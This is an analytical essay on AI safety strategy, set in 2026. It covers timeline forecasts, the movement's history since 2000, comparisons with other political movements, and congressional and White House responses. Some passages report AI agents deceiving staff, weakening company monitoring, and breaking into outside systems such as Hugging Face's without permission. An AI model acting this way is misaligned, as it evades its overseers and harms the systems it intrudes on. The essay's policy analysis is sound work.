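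The main reason to expect an early deadline is that companies may make the decisive choices in private, once AI does most of their research. METR found that AI doesn't do most of it yet. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, researchers at Anthropic mainly use AI as an assistant, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. The article also describes three internal models that Anthropic finished training between July and October and had not released.

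Outsiders therefore see progress late. Mowshowitz accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could have argued that there was one jump and no lasting acceleration. The internal models ruled this out. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that policymakers struggle to judge the rate of progress because most of the research happens inside the leading companies.

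Competition could also bring the deadline forward. McCandlish defended the redactions partly by saying the details would help other developers go faster, so competition limits what the public can learn. Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares on the stock market. Once investors have paid for rapid growth and customers have built their businesses around the next model, more people will lose money if a government intervenes. A law that could pass in 2027 might therefore be impossible to pass by 2030, whatever AI can do by then.

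But there may be a long gap between impressive AI and irreversible change. Metaculus forecasters expect about 28 months between the first weakly general system and the first superintelligent one, and they give a 25% chance that the gap will exceed 117 months, nearly ten years. If Naam is right about real work, companies and governments will also take longer to hand important jobs to AI than one would expect from the benchmarks. During such a gap, voters and officials could see what AI does and respond. Ord imagines a 2035 with double-digit unemployment and strong public feeling about AI, in which governments might accept rules they would reject today.

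Governments can still act, and some people in the industry are asking them to, but for now governments seem to lack the will more than the power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to slow down. By December, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, Amodei had published a second essay with five things that AI legislation should include. The Indian Express reports that President Trump disagreed with the call to slow down.

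The case for an early deadline looks stronger for the risk of losing control of AI. An AI company can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals or law firms to adopt AI, so slow adoption elsewhere gives little protection. For harms that spread through the wider economy, such as mass unemployment, slow adoption would give outsiders more time.

A successful campaign could also delay the deadline. Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, but AI safety is partly an attempt to slow it down.

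### Planning on under ten years, or on over twenty

People who plan on less than ten years argue that AI only needs to master AI research, not every profession, to become dangerous. That research is largely programming and running experiments on computers, the work at which AI is improving fastest. Better AI then speeds up the research that produces better AI. In August, three methods of estimating when an automated coder will arrive gave similar dates, and in November most of the simple extrapolations in Lifland and colleagues' update put the superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They don't think companies are on track to make such a system safe, and Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as being very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months. On this view, a plan that needs until 2040 is useless in the cases where help matters most.

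The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems because the same people chose the inputs to all of them. They said in August that they tried not to look at the results while choosing, though they might have been biased anyway. Personal intuition also matters a good deal. When asked why Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed, an AI Futures Project author said the biggest difference outside the model's explicit parameters was probably "pure vibes". Readers of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) pointed out that the two forecasts hadn't converged as more evidence came in, and one of the forecasters agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

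People who plan on twenty years or more can reply that AGI in the institute's sense covers every kind of office work, including work that is hard to score. They expect the last and messiest parts of a job to take much longer than the parts that benchmarks test, and Naam's data from inside OpenAI and Google fit this expectation. The experts' figures imply about a 60% chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2050. If that is right, the next twenty years will most likely pass without AGI, and a movement that used up its money and goodwill by 2030 would be badly placed for the decades that followed. Ord, whose timelines are broad rather than long, suspects that people in the field already undervalue slow projects.

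This reply works only if the deadline stays close to AGI. If outsiders lose their say in decisions once AI excels at AI research alone, then forecasts of when AI will be able to do every office job are about the wrong event. The short-timeline side has the better argument here, but it lacks good evidence that AI research will be fully automated in a year or two rather than stall on some part that the benchmarks miss.

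### What "one decade or less" means

The argument against patient strategies relied only on the assumption that the decisive choices about AI may come within ten years, which is well supported. Even Ord, whose median estimate for transformative AI is 2038, gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, and the decisive choices could come before it does.

Planning for "one decade or less" means heavily discounting any project whose first useful effect comes after 2036. The size of the discount depends on the forecast. Such a project keeps about a quarter of the value it would have if it were certain to take effect in time under Metaculus's October forecast, and more than half under Ord's. Both figures are based on a deadline set at AI's arrival, and an earlier deadline would lower them.

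The phrase doesn't mean that AI safety is sure to have ten years. Someone who treats it as a schedule and plans for results in 2035 is ignoring the forecasts for 2027, just as someone who plans for 2060 is. Work on a longer schedule can still be worthwhile, since every forecast in the table for something broader than coding gives more than a one-in-five chance that it will take over ten years, although Kokotajlo has since shortened his.

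## What has AI safety achieved since 2000?

AI safety's oldest organisation dates from 2000. Since then the movement has developed a body of ideas, found people and money, and gained the attention of a prime minister and the heads of AI companies. It has achieved much less in binding rules, and it may have helped to start the race it now wants to slow. Most of its people and nearly all of its political experience date from the last few years, so its age gives it less of a head start than one might think.

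### From mailing lists to Bletchley Park

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky had been writing about superintelligent AI on futurist mailing lists, and had released "Coding a Transhuman AI" two months earlier. The institute at first hoped to build such an AI, but turned to the dangers over the next few years. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. MIRI describes itself as the first organisation to treat the alignment of superintelligent AI (making sure it pursues the goals people want) as a technical problem.

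The Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford University in 2005 under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, with three years of funding. The main source for its history is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a memoir by a long-serving researcher who warns that it is neither complete nor unbiased. AI was not the institute's main subject at first. Its first major project was an EU-funded study of human enhancement, and AI was one topic among several at its 2008 conference on global catastrophes.

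That changed almost by accident, when the AI chapter of a book Bostrom had started in 2009 on threats to humanity's survival grew into a book of its own, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. Meanwhile, the institute held its first conference on AI in January 2011 and hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. So for much of its first decade, the movement either worked on other subjects or relied on a handful of people.

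In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the same risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico that brought safety advocates together with mainstream AI researchers. Bostrom spoke at the United Nations that October. But few politicians took much interest until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In November the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks. Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models.

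In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a non-binding statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Its signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, an ally of Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, who served under Obama and Biden. The 2023 statement, also non-binding, contained no demand this definite, which is probably one reason company heads could sign it.

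The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024 after nineteen years because of bureaucratic obstacles at Oxford, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*. The London School of Economics, which the Fabians founded, is still teaching. But Sandberg says the Oxford institute meant to start work on neglected subjects and then hand them to others, and by 2024 many other organisations were working on AI safety.

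### People and money

In its early years the Future of Humanity Institute employed three researchers besides its director. By 2022 about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 100 on policy and other non-technical work. By 2025 the figures were roughly 600 and 500.

These are rough counts of staff at organisations that work on AI safety. They miss academics who do relevant research but don't call it AI safety, and they probably include some people at broad policy institutes who rarely think about advanced AI. Some of the increase may also come from a more thorough search. If the counts are accurate, 700 of the 1,100 jobs in 2025 had not existed three years before, and policy staff had grown fivefold while research staff had doubled.

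Money was scarce at first. Sandberg recalls that the Oxford institute sometimes researched less relevant topics to pay the bills. Open Philanthropy changed this, giving MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) reports that Open Philanthropy also directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, $10.5 million to the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, for work on AI governance in 2023, and about $15 million to small AI policy groups in 2024.

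The EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis* puts philanthropic funding for the whole AI safety field at $110 million to $130 million in 2024. That page collects other people's estimates, so the figure is rough. If it is anywhere near right, AI safety spends about twice as much each year as the Hewlett Foundation's whole programme against neoliberalism, which soon had allies in the White House. A lack of money is therefore unlikely to be the movement's main constraint.

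### How it compares with the older movements

The table counts years from each movement's founding: 2000 for AI safety, 1947 for the Mont Pelerin Society and 1982 for the Federalist Society.

| Stage | AI safety | Mont Pelerin network | Federalist Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | *Superintelligence*, 2014: year 14 | *Capitalism and Freedom*, 1962: year 15 | Statement of principles, 1982: year 0 |
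| People | About 1,100 staff in 2025: year 25 | Gradual, from year 0 to the 1970s | More than 40,000 members by 2015: year 33 |
| Institutions | Future of Humanity Institute, 2005: year 5 | Institute of Economic Affairs, 1955: year 8 | Conservative law firms already existed |
| Access to people in power | Bletchley summit, 2023: year 23 | Mainly the 1970s: from year 23 | Meese's Justice Department, 1985: year 3 |
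| Policy | No comparable victory by 2026: year 26 | Thatcher's election, 1979: year 32 | Supreme Court decisions, 2022: year 40 |

AI safety seems to have kept pace with the neoliberals surprisingly well. Both movements had a major book after about fifteen years and the attention of senior politicians after about twenty-three. I would not read much into the second similarity, because its timing had more to do with ChatGPT's success than with the movement's age.

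Doctrine is also a looser match than the table implies, because *Capitalism and Freedom* proposes a long list of policies, while *Superintelligence* mostly explains a problem.

The movement still lacks an agreed programme. Landau-Taylor observes that some members want laws requiring AI models to pass safety tests, while others think such tests give false comfort. Some want export controls to keep the West ahead of China, and others want a treaty with China. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, points out in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* that the field doesn't have a scientific consensus behind it either.

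Few people in AI safety have had time to reach senior posts, because hardly anyone belonged to the movement twenty years ago. One exception is Jason Matheny, who once worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and was running RAND when it received the 2023 grant. But someone who joined the field at twenty-four in 2022 will be only thirty-eight in 2036.

### Did the movement speed up AI?

Ben Landau-Taylor took part in the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, until about 2016. He now thinks the movement has brought about what it fears. For two decades its members told people that superintelligent AI was possible and would be immensely powerful, and some of the people who believed them set out to build it.

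Much of his evidence concerns how three leading AI companies began:

- **DeepMind (2010).** Its first investor, Peter Thiel, was a donor to the Singularity Institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Jaan Tallinn, another important donor to the movement, also invested early.
- **OpenAI (2015).** Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at the Puerto Rico conference and helped to found OpenAI months later. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, who led the funder.
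- **Anthropic (2021).** Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI to start it, citing concerns about alignment. It soon received $500 million from FTX, the company of Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of effective altruism's largest donors.

Other sources support parts of this. Sandberg's memoir has a photograph of Demis Hassabis, of the newly founded DeepMind, speaking at the Oxford institute's 2011 conference. Transformer reports that the writings of AI "doomers" inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI. Landau-Taylor adds that from 2015 effective altruists invited the companies' leaders to recruit at their conferences. He also says the danger was foreseeable, since two leading rationalists, including the head of MIRI, agreed when he asked them in 2013 that raising awareness could plausibly speed up AI.

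This is good evidence that the movement helped the companies to start. It doesn't show how much later powerful AI would have come without those companies, and people usually reply that it would have come anyway. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017, and the chips that made large models practical came out of the market for video games. Big technology companies had plenty of commercial reasons to combine the two.

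But "anyway" could mean a year later or ten years later. OpenAI bet earlier than most on making models much larger, and ChatGPT set off a rush among its rivals. If the movement's help brought powerful AI forward by even three years, that is a large loss to people who think they may have ten years left. The movement probably sped up AI development somewhat, though nobody has a good estimate of how much.

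Defenders can also argue that the movement got something in return, since the companies employ safety researchers, their leaders signed the 2023 statement, and Anthropic let METR study the company from the inside. Companies founded by people with no interest in these risks might have done none of this. By the rough count above, though, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together employed only about 85 of the 620 or so technical safety researchers in 2025.

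Access has also turned out to give less influence than it seemed to. Helen Toner, who took over Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board, was among the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back in charge within days. MIRI says its own efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency", and it now wants AI development to stop until someone solves alignment.

Landau-Taylor expects the same mistake with governments. If campaigners convince the US government that AI is the key to the future, he argues, it will pay for military AI research instead of stopping AI through regulation. He also sees no point in delaying AI, because American institutions have been getting worse and a later government may handle AI worse than the present one. He would rather people improved institutions in general, which would help whenever AI arrives.

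Many supporters of delay want more years for technical research on alignment, which his argument about time doesn't address. Research can accumulate even while governments decline, though this reply depends on the research making progress, which MIRI doubts. His warning about governments is harder to dismiss, since politicians can be persuaded that AI matters without being persuaded to be careful with it.

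### Why briefing leaders stopped working

In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Anton Leicht reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. Leicht attributes the successes of 2023 to shaping leaders' first impressions of AI. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met repeatedly with prominent safety advocates. Britain then set up its AI safety institute and hosted the Bletchley summit, and a later summit in Seoul produced further commitments.

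This worked because politicians knew they didn't understand AI and wanted someone to explain it. The few people who could were able to add their own warnings and proposals, and politicians took it all as neutral expertise.

By the time Leicht was writing, after Vice President JD Vance had disavowed safety as the theme of the 2025 Paris summit, both advantages were gone. Politicians had learned more about AI, though Leicht thinks they overestimated how much, and they no longer wanted basic briefings. The experts had also acquired political reputations. An aide could look up which side someone had taken on SB 1047, a fiercely contested California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and many Republicans associated AI safety with Biden.

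One of Leicht's readers compared this to the American debate over banning nuclear tests. Scientists who favoured a ban relied on their standing as experts, and lost some of that standing when equally qualified scientists argued that a ban wouldn't work.

Leicht then looks at other ways to get politicians to act and finds that AI safety is short of all of them. Voters tell pollsters they favour safety rules, but they don't rank the issue among their priorities. Neither American party has made it part of its platform. Republicans treat AI safety as a Democratic cause even though Democrats did not campaign on it, so it suffers when Democrats lose and gains little when they win.

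The parties can sometimes make quiet deals on subjects that the public ignores. These deals usually have to require little sacrifice, and many of the movement's demands require more. Slowing AI could reduce economic growth, and opponents can say that it gives China the lead.

Leicht warns against renaming "AI safety" as "AI security" while asking for the same things, which he says won't fool anyone for long. He also warns against easy victories, such as a broad state law or an alliance with businesses that fear competition from AI, because they may tie the movement to unpopular measures and make a real change of direction harder. He suggests that the movement decide which of its 2023 demands it is willing to give up.

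Leicht's diagnosis is convincing, but his second warning assumes, as patient strategies do, that the movement can save its political capital for a better fight later. Someone who expects the deadline within three years has little reason to save it, and even a flawed law might be worth having. Leicht sees part of this difficulty. He says a plan to change the movement's image slowly is "not remotely good enough", and he doesn't want to wait for a disaster to change minds, because the first serious accident might be catastrophic.

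### Does the movement understand politics?

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks the problem is more fundamental than tactics. In a talk published as *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (Ngo, 2025), he divides the movement's history into three waves. In the first, from 2005 to about 2013, people worked out the ideas. In the second, they started trying to have an effect, with large funders, *Superintelligence* and the founding of OpenAI. In the third, which is happening now, their actions influence national politics, and Ngo thinks the habits that served them earlier can do harm.

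A funder or a start-up can make many risky bets, because a failed one loses little and a success may be huge. A movement that shapes regulation can do much more harm if it fails, by getting a bad law passed. Ngo's main example is environmentalism, which he blames for blocking nuclear power and so worsening climate change. He can imagine AI safety doing similar damage, for instance by stopping the release of open models that safety researchers need, or by centralising control over AI so much that it becomes easier to seize.

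Ngo also thinks the movement has paid too little attention to why people disagree about AI. Some mainly fear that AI will let small groups cause enormous harm, for example with biological weapons, and want central control. Others mainly fear that a few companies, officials or AI systems will gain too much power, and want control spread out. He associates the first view with Democrats and East Coast institutions, and the second with Republicans and Silicon Valley. He worries that the movement will split along party lines, and suggests AI rules need checks and balances strong enough for both camps to trust.

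Several readers pointed out that many people on the left also fear concentrated power, especially in the hands of technology companies. Others doubted that Elon Musk, one of Ngo's examples, really wants to decentralise power, and Ngo agreed that he should have separated what people say they stand for from what they want. One reader complained that advice to be virtuous, another of Ngo's themes, gives people no practical guidance.

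The talk also shows how easily this sort of thinking goes wrong. Ngo used the gap between American and European growth to argue that regulation holds Europe back, but a reader calculated that faster population growth in the United States explained almost all of the gap. Other readers then disputed the productivity figures. These disputes don't refute Ngo's claim that the movement needs better political thinking, but they suggest that having existing members theorise about politics won't produce it quickly.

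One reader also objected that advocates had pushed for regulation too early, before the public cared about AI, and so had helped make it a partisan issue. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo expects more people to join the cause as AI improves, and warns that attempts to control others tend to backfire. If they are right, some of the movement's best opportunities may come late, possibly too late.

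### Year 26 or year 3?

If AI safety took as long to succeed as the Mont Pelerin Society did, it would succeed in 2032 counting from 2000, or in 2055 counting from the summit and statement of 2023.

Counting from 2000 overstates how long AI safety has worked as a policy movement. The neoliberals spent their first decades developing policies and placing their students in universities, while for much of the same period AI safety consisted of a few people with no policies to propose. When ChatGPT opened a policy window, the movement had respected experts and a clear account of the danger. It got a summit, a testing institute and several voluntary commitments, which is roughly what one would expect from a movement with good arguments but no detailed programme.

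But 2023 is too late a starting point for the movement's ideas and contacts. Without the earlier work, a movement founded that year would not have had *Superintelligence*, the Oxford researchers or acquaintances at the top of every major AI company, and it could hardly have arranged the extinction statement in a few months. For winning votes, getting a political party to take up the cause and building alliances, the movement does seem to be in about year 3.

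The movement has begun to behave accordingly. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group linked to a network of political action committees, ran advertisements against a lawmaker over plans for federal law to override state AI laws. The advertisements didn't discuss AI safety. Leicht thinks the coalition behind them believes it benefits from waiting, because public concern is growing and the deal on offer should keep improving.

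Holding out for a better law is a sensible bargaining strategy when a movement has decades ahead of it. It fits poorly with the view, common in the AI safety movement, that the decisive choices may come within a few years, because companies keep training new models without such a law in the meantime.

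## Does fast-moving technology defeat a slow strategy?

Fast-moving technology defeats the parts of a slow strategy that depend on technical detail. A limit on the computing power used to train a model can become useless within a few years, while a demand for independent audits stays useful much longer. Fast technology also helps a movement, because new abilities and accidents keep putting AI back on the political agenda. In the summer and autumn of 2026, American politicians took up AI safety within weeks of a serious incident, but Congress had passed no AI safety law by the start of December.

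### Demands that went out of date

The neoliberals could make much the same demands for thirty years, including privatisation, deregulation and control of the money supply. A 1950s pamphlet on selling the railways would still have made sense in 1979, because a state-owned railway had barely changed. The neoliberals' most technical demand, control of the money supply, was the least durable. Thatcher's government set targets for money supply growth in 1980. By 1987 it still wanted low inflation but had dropped the main target, partly because financial deregulation had made the figures hard to interpret.

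Leicht argues that most of AI safety's specific demands have this problem, because nobody knows much yet about which policies will work, and the relevant facts keep changing. Leicht gives two examples of demands that would be unworkable today: a pause at GPT-4-level capabilities and a threshold of about 10²⁵ training operations.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. The demand depended on GPT-4 being the most capable model and on only a few companies being close to surpassing it. Many companies have since surpassed it, including several in China. Enforcing that limit now would mean withdrawing most of the AI products people use, and would require the agreement of both the Chinese and US governments.

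The European Union's AI Act places extra safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold makes sense if the most dangerous models are the ones that took the most computing to train. But developers now also improve models through post-training, which refines a model after its main training run, and through inference, the computing a model uses while it works on a task. Leicht lists both among the things that keep shifting.

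Suppose one company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and the model answers questions immediately. Another company trains its model with only 8 × 10²⁴ operations but lets it work for hours on each task. The second model may well be more dangerous, but the threshold covers only the first.

Leicht also mentions that Chinese models are competitive. Limiting only Western companies seemed to have fairly small downsides when Chinese companies were far behind, but those downsides seem larger once the gap is small.

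American lawmakers have partly moved from measuring models to measuring companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would base its audits and assessments on a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Anthropic published a framework in June 2026 that covers developers of very large models if they have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A company can't escape a revenue test by training its models differently, so these limits should last longer than limits based on models, though they would miss a small company that caught up without spending much.

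### Nobody can see the risk fall

Leicht's other worry is that a movement can't tell whether it is winning. Road-safety campaigners can switch from seat belts to car design to speed limits, and judge each switch by the number of deaths. The neoliberals could watch inflation fall and count the industries that governments had sold. But if a new rule cut the chance of human extinction from 2% to 1%, nobody would notice.

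AI safety advocates can count the laws they help to pass, but that measures their influence, not whether the laws do any good. Some apparent victories may even be harmful. Leicht gives the example of a company that stops releasing its most advanced models and uses them only internally, which looks cautious but leaves outsiders knowing less about the most capable systems. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in September that it would not release its newest model because of safety concerns. Outsiders can't easily tell how much that reduced the danger.

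Incident reports could become a partial measure. The FRONTIER Act would make developers report incidents, so officials could see whether accidents became rarer. But the count would also rise if companies got better at noticing accidents, and it could fall if AI systems got better at concealing them. Concealment is plausible, since OpenAI reported in October that some of its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

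### Principles last longer than thresholds

One reply to Leicht is that a movement should campaign for principles and leave the thresholds to whoever drafts the law. The 2023 letter is a convenient test because it contained both principles and thresholds. It called for a pause, which governments should impose if companies refused, and for independent auditing, liability for harm caused by AI, and dedicated AI regulators. An open letter from the 2015 Puerto Rico conference had called mainly for research, which the movement still wants.

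Nearly all of this is still being discussed. The table draws mostly on Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), and its liability entry draws on MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

| Demand in the 2023 letter | Who was making it in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Independent audits | Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act |
| Liability for harm | Senator Josh Hawley, for AI agents that a company designs recklessly |
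| A dedicated regulator | Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed, who wants an independent AI safety agency |
| Government power to stop development | Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, through emergency orders that could also cover internal use |
| A pause above GPT-4 | Campaigners still want a pause, but have dropped GPT-4 as the line |

Even the call for a pause has lasted as a principle. Yeni Şafak reports that hundreds of people marched through London for a pause in November, and that one of them asked for an immediate moratorium on training the larger systems.

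This test makes the principles look better than they are, because a demand can stay current for a long time if nobody meets it. People still ask Congress for audits partly because Congress has never required them.

Principles also last because they leave out difficult details, which someone then has to settle in a hurry. On 16 September, the Republican senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track a bill that would have required a "kill switch" in advanced AI models. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul objected that such an open-ended rule might make doctors build kill switches into prescription software. Paul offered a committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay. Kennedy had used a procedure that a single senator can block, so the bill's failure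 doesn't show how a majority would have voted.

"Independent audit" can be interpreted just as loosely. Under a draft bill from Anthropic, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report imminent dangers to it within 72 hours. The accord that Trump and six companies signed in September also promises an independent auditor, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single way of testing. A movement that asked only for "independent audits" could claim either the bill or the accord as a victory.

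It therefore needs people who keep turning the principle into an up-to-date draft. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan was already rewriting the FRONTIER Act within months of introducing it. The new version would add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones with little human involvement. A few specialists can make such revisions quickly, but Leicht points out that this is much harder for a popular movement, whose members may see a changed demand as a betrayal.

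### Fast technology opens windows

The neoliberals waited up to seventeen years for an opening after they had a programme. AI safety has had two openings in less than four years, one after ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and another in the summer of 2026.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google later disclosed other cases in which their systems had broken into or probed outside systems without permission. Some of OpenAI's cases involved American and Australian government websites. According to Baker Botts, none of the incidents disclosed by early November had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Leicht had feared that the first serious accident might be catastrophic, but milder ones came first.

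Congress began to act on AI safety in early September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. The proposals under discussion would require developers to take reasonable precautions, let government auditors test models, and create a way to block unsafe releases through the courts. Six days later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the midterm elections as "essentially shut". By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

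The House had only one week left before its election break, which explains part of this, but President Trump's position explains more. On 14 September he called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and suggested he wouldn't sign new rules for AI, according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

The White House produced its own response on 29 September, when Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. The text is 308 words long, according to Associated Press'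 *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation* (2026).

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Twelve days later three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train or test AI agents.

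The American and Chinese governments also moved quickly. In late September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They met again for an hour on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes.

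The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump told the summit the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two rival governments went from a safety channel to a reported understanding on military AI in under two months, which is fast for diplomacy, but neither has accepted any limit on how its companies train AI.

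### Little of it binds anyone

The accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". It suggests only that legislation might be sensible "over time". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that Joe Biden had obtained voluntary safety commitments from similar companies in July and September 2023. So the second window produced the same kind of federal promise as the first, although AI had become much more powerful by then. David Robinson, who had recently left a senior safety job at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that the accord was "no substitute for hard law" and that new generations of models arrive weeks apart.

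The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has been more forceful. By mid-October it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about the incidents and their safeguards, and later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The companies have to answer, but they don't have to change how they train or test AI. The FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, a legal category much older than modern AI, which is some evidence that broad legal principles stay useful as technology changes.

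Export controls show how fast a government can act when it already has the power. On 29 October The New York Times reported a scandal that drew attention to sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Officials may well have been preparing the rule before the scandal broke, but they didn't need a new act of Congress to issue it.

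The FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary a similar standing power over AI development in cases of "imminent catastrophic risk". If a movement won such a power before an accident, the government could use it within weeks of one. That makes it a better long-term goal than any particular threshold, provided officials are willing to use it.

### Were prepared proposals used?

Lawmakers already had proposals, but none became law. The FRONTIER Act may not have been ready before the Hugging Face break-in, since Crowell & Moring date its introduction to June and WLRN to July. The Senate negotiators were less prepared. In mid-September they were still debating how much power the government should have, and Reuters couldn't find out what would count as "reasonable" precautions. A finished text would have helped them use the few days they had, but Trump could still have vetoed the bill.

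Anthropic used the opening well by turning its June framework into a draft bill, which it was circulating among congressional offices by mid-October. As Lau and colleagues describe the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a court to block a model only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent. The disaster would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, and the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also override some state laws.

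Safety advocates complained that Anthropic's draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argued that it could make dangerous models harder to block than under current law. Anthropic quickly responded that it would change the part on state laws and reconsider the thresholds. But a policy window helps anyone who has a draft ready, and here the advocates were reacting to one written by a company that the law would regulate.

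The November elections may have extended this window. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That is a big change from when Leicht could say that voters cared little about AI safety, although the question also covered data centres, which many people dislike for using so much electricity and water. Democrats won both houses, and a spokeswoman for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, promised comprehensive AI legislation, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Ted Cruz, a leading Republican in the talks, also hopes for agreement on catastrophic risk.

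Trump can still veto a bill, and Congress can override him only with a two-thirds vote in each house. With 56 senators, the Democrats would need eleven Republicans. If they can't get those votes and Trump doesn't change his mind, a federal law will have to wait until at least January 2029, which could be too late on the shorter AI timelines.

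## What does the climate movement show about working against a deadline?

The climate movement has missed its best-known target, but it has probably reduced future warming. In 2015 governments agreed to try to limit warming to 1.5°C, and the United Nations now considers passing that level inevitable. Forecasts of warming by 2100 have also fallen since then. Late and partial work was worth doing because every tenth of a degree matters. People worried about losing control of AI can't be sure that late or partial work will help in the same way.

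### From Hansen's testimony to the Inflation Reduction Act

Some scientists saw climate change as a potentially serious problem as early as the 1950s, but 1988 is a better starting date for the politics. That June, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that human activity was already warming the planet.

| Year | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Hansen testifies | UN agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to review the science |
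| 1992 | Governments sign the UN climate convention | No binding limits on emissions |
| 1997 | Governments adopt the Kyoto Protocol | Binding limits for richer countries only, and the United States never ratifies |
| 2015 | Governments adopt the Paris Agreement | Each country sets its own target |
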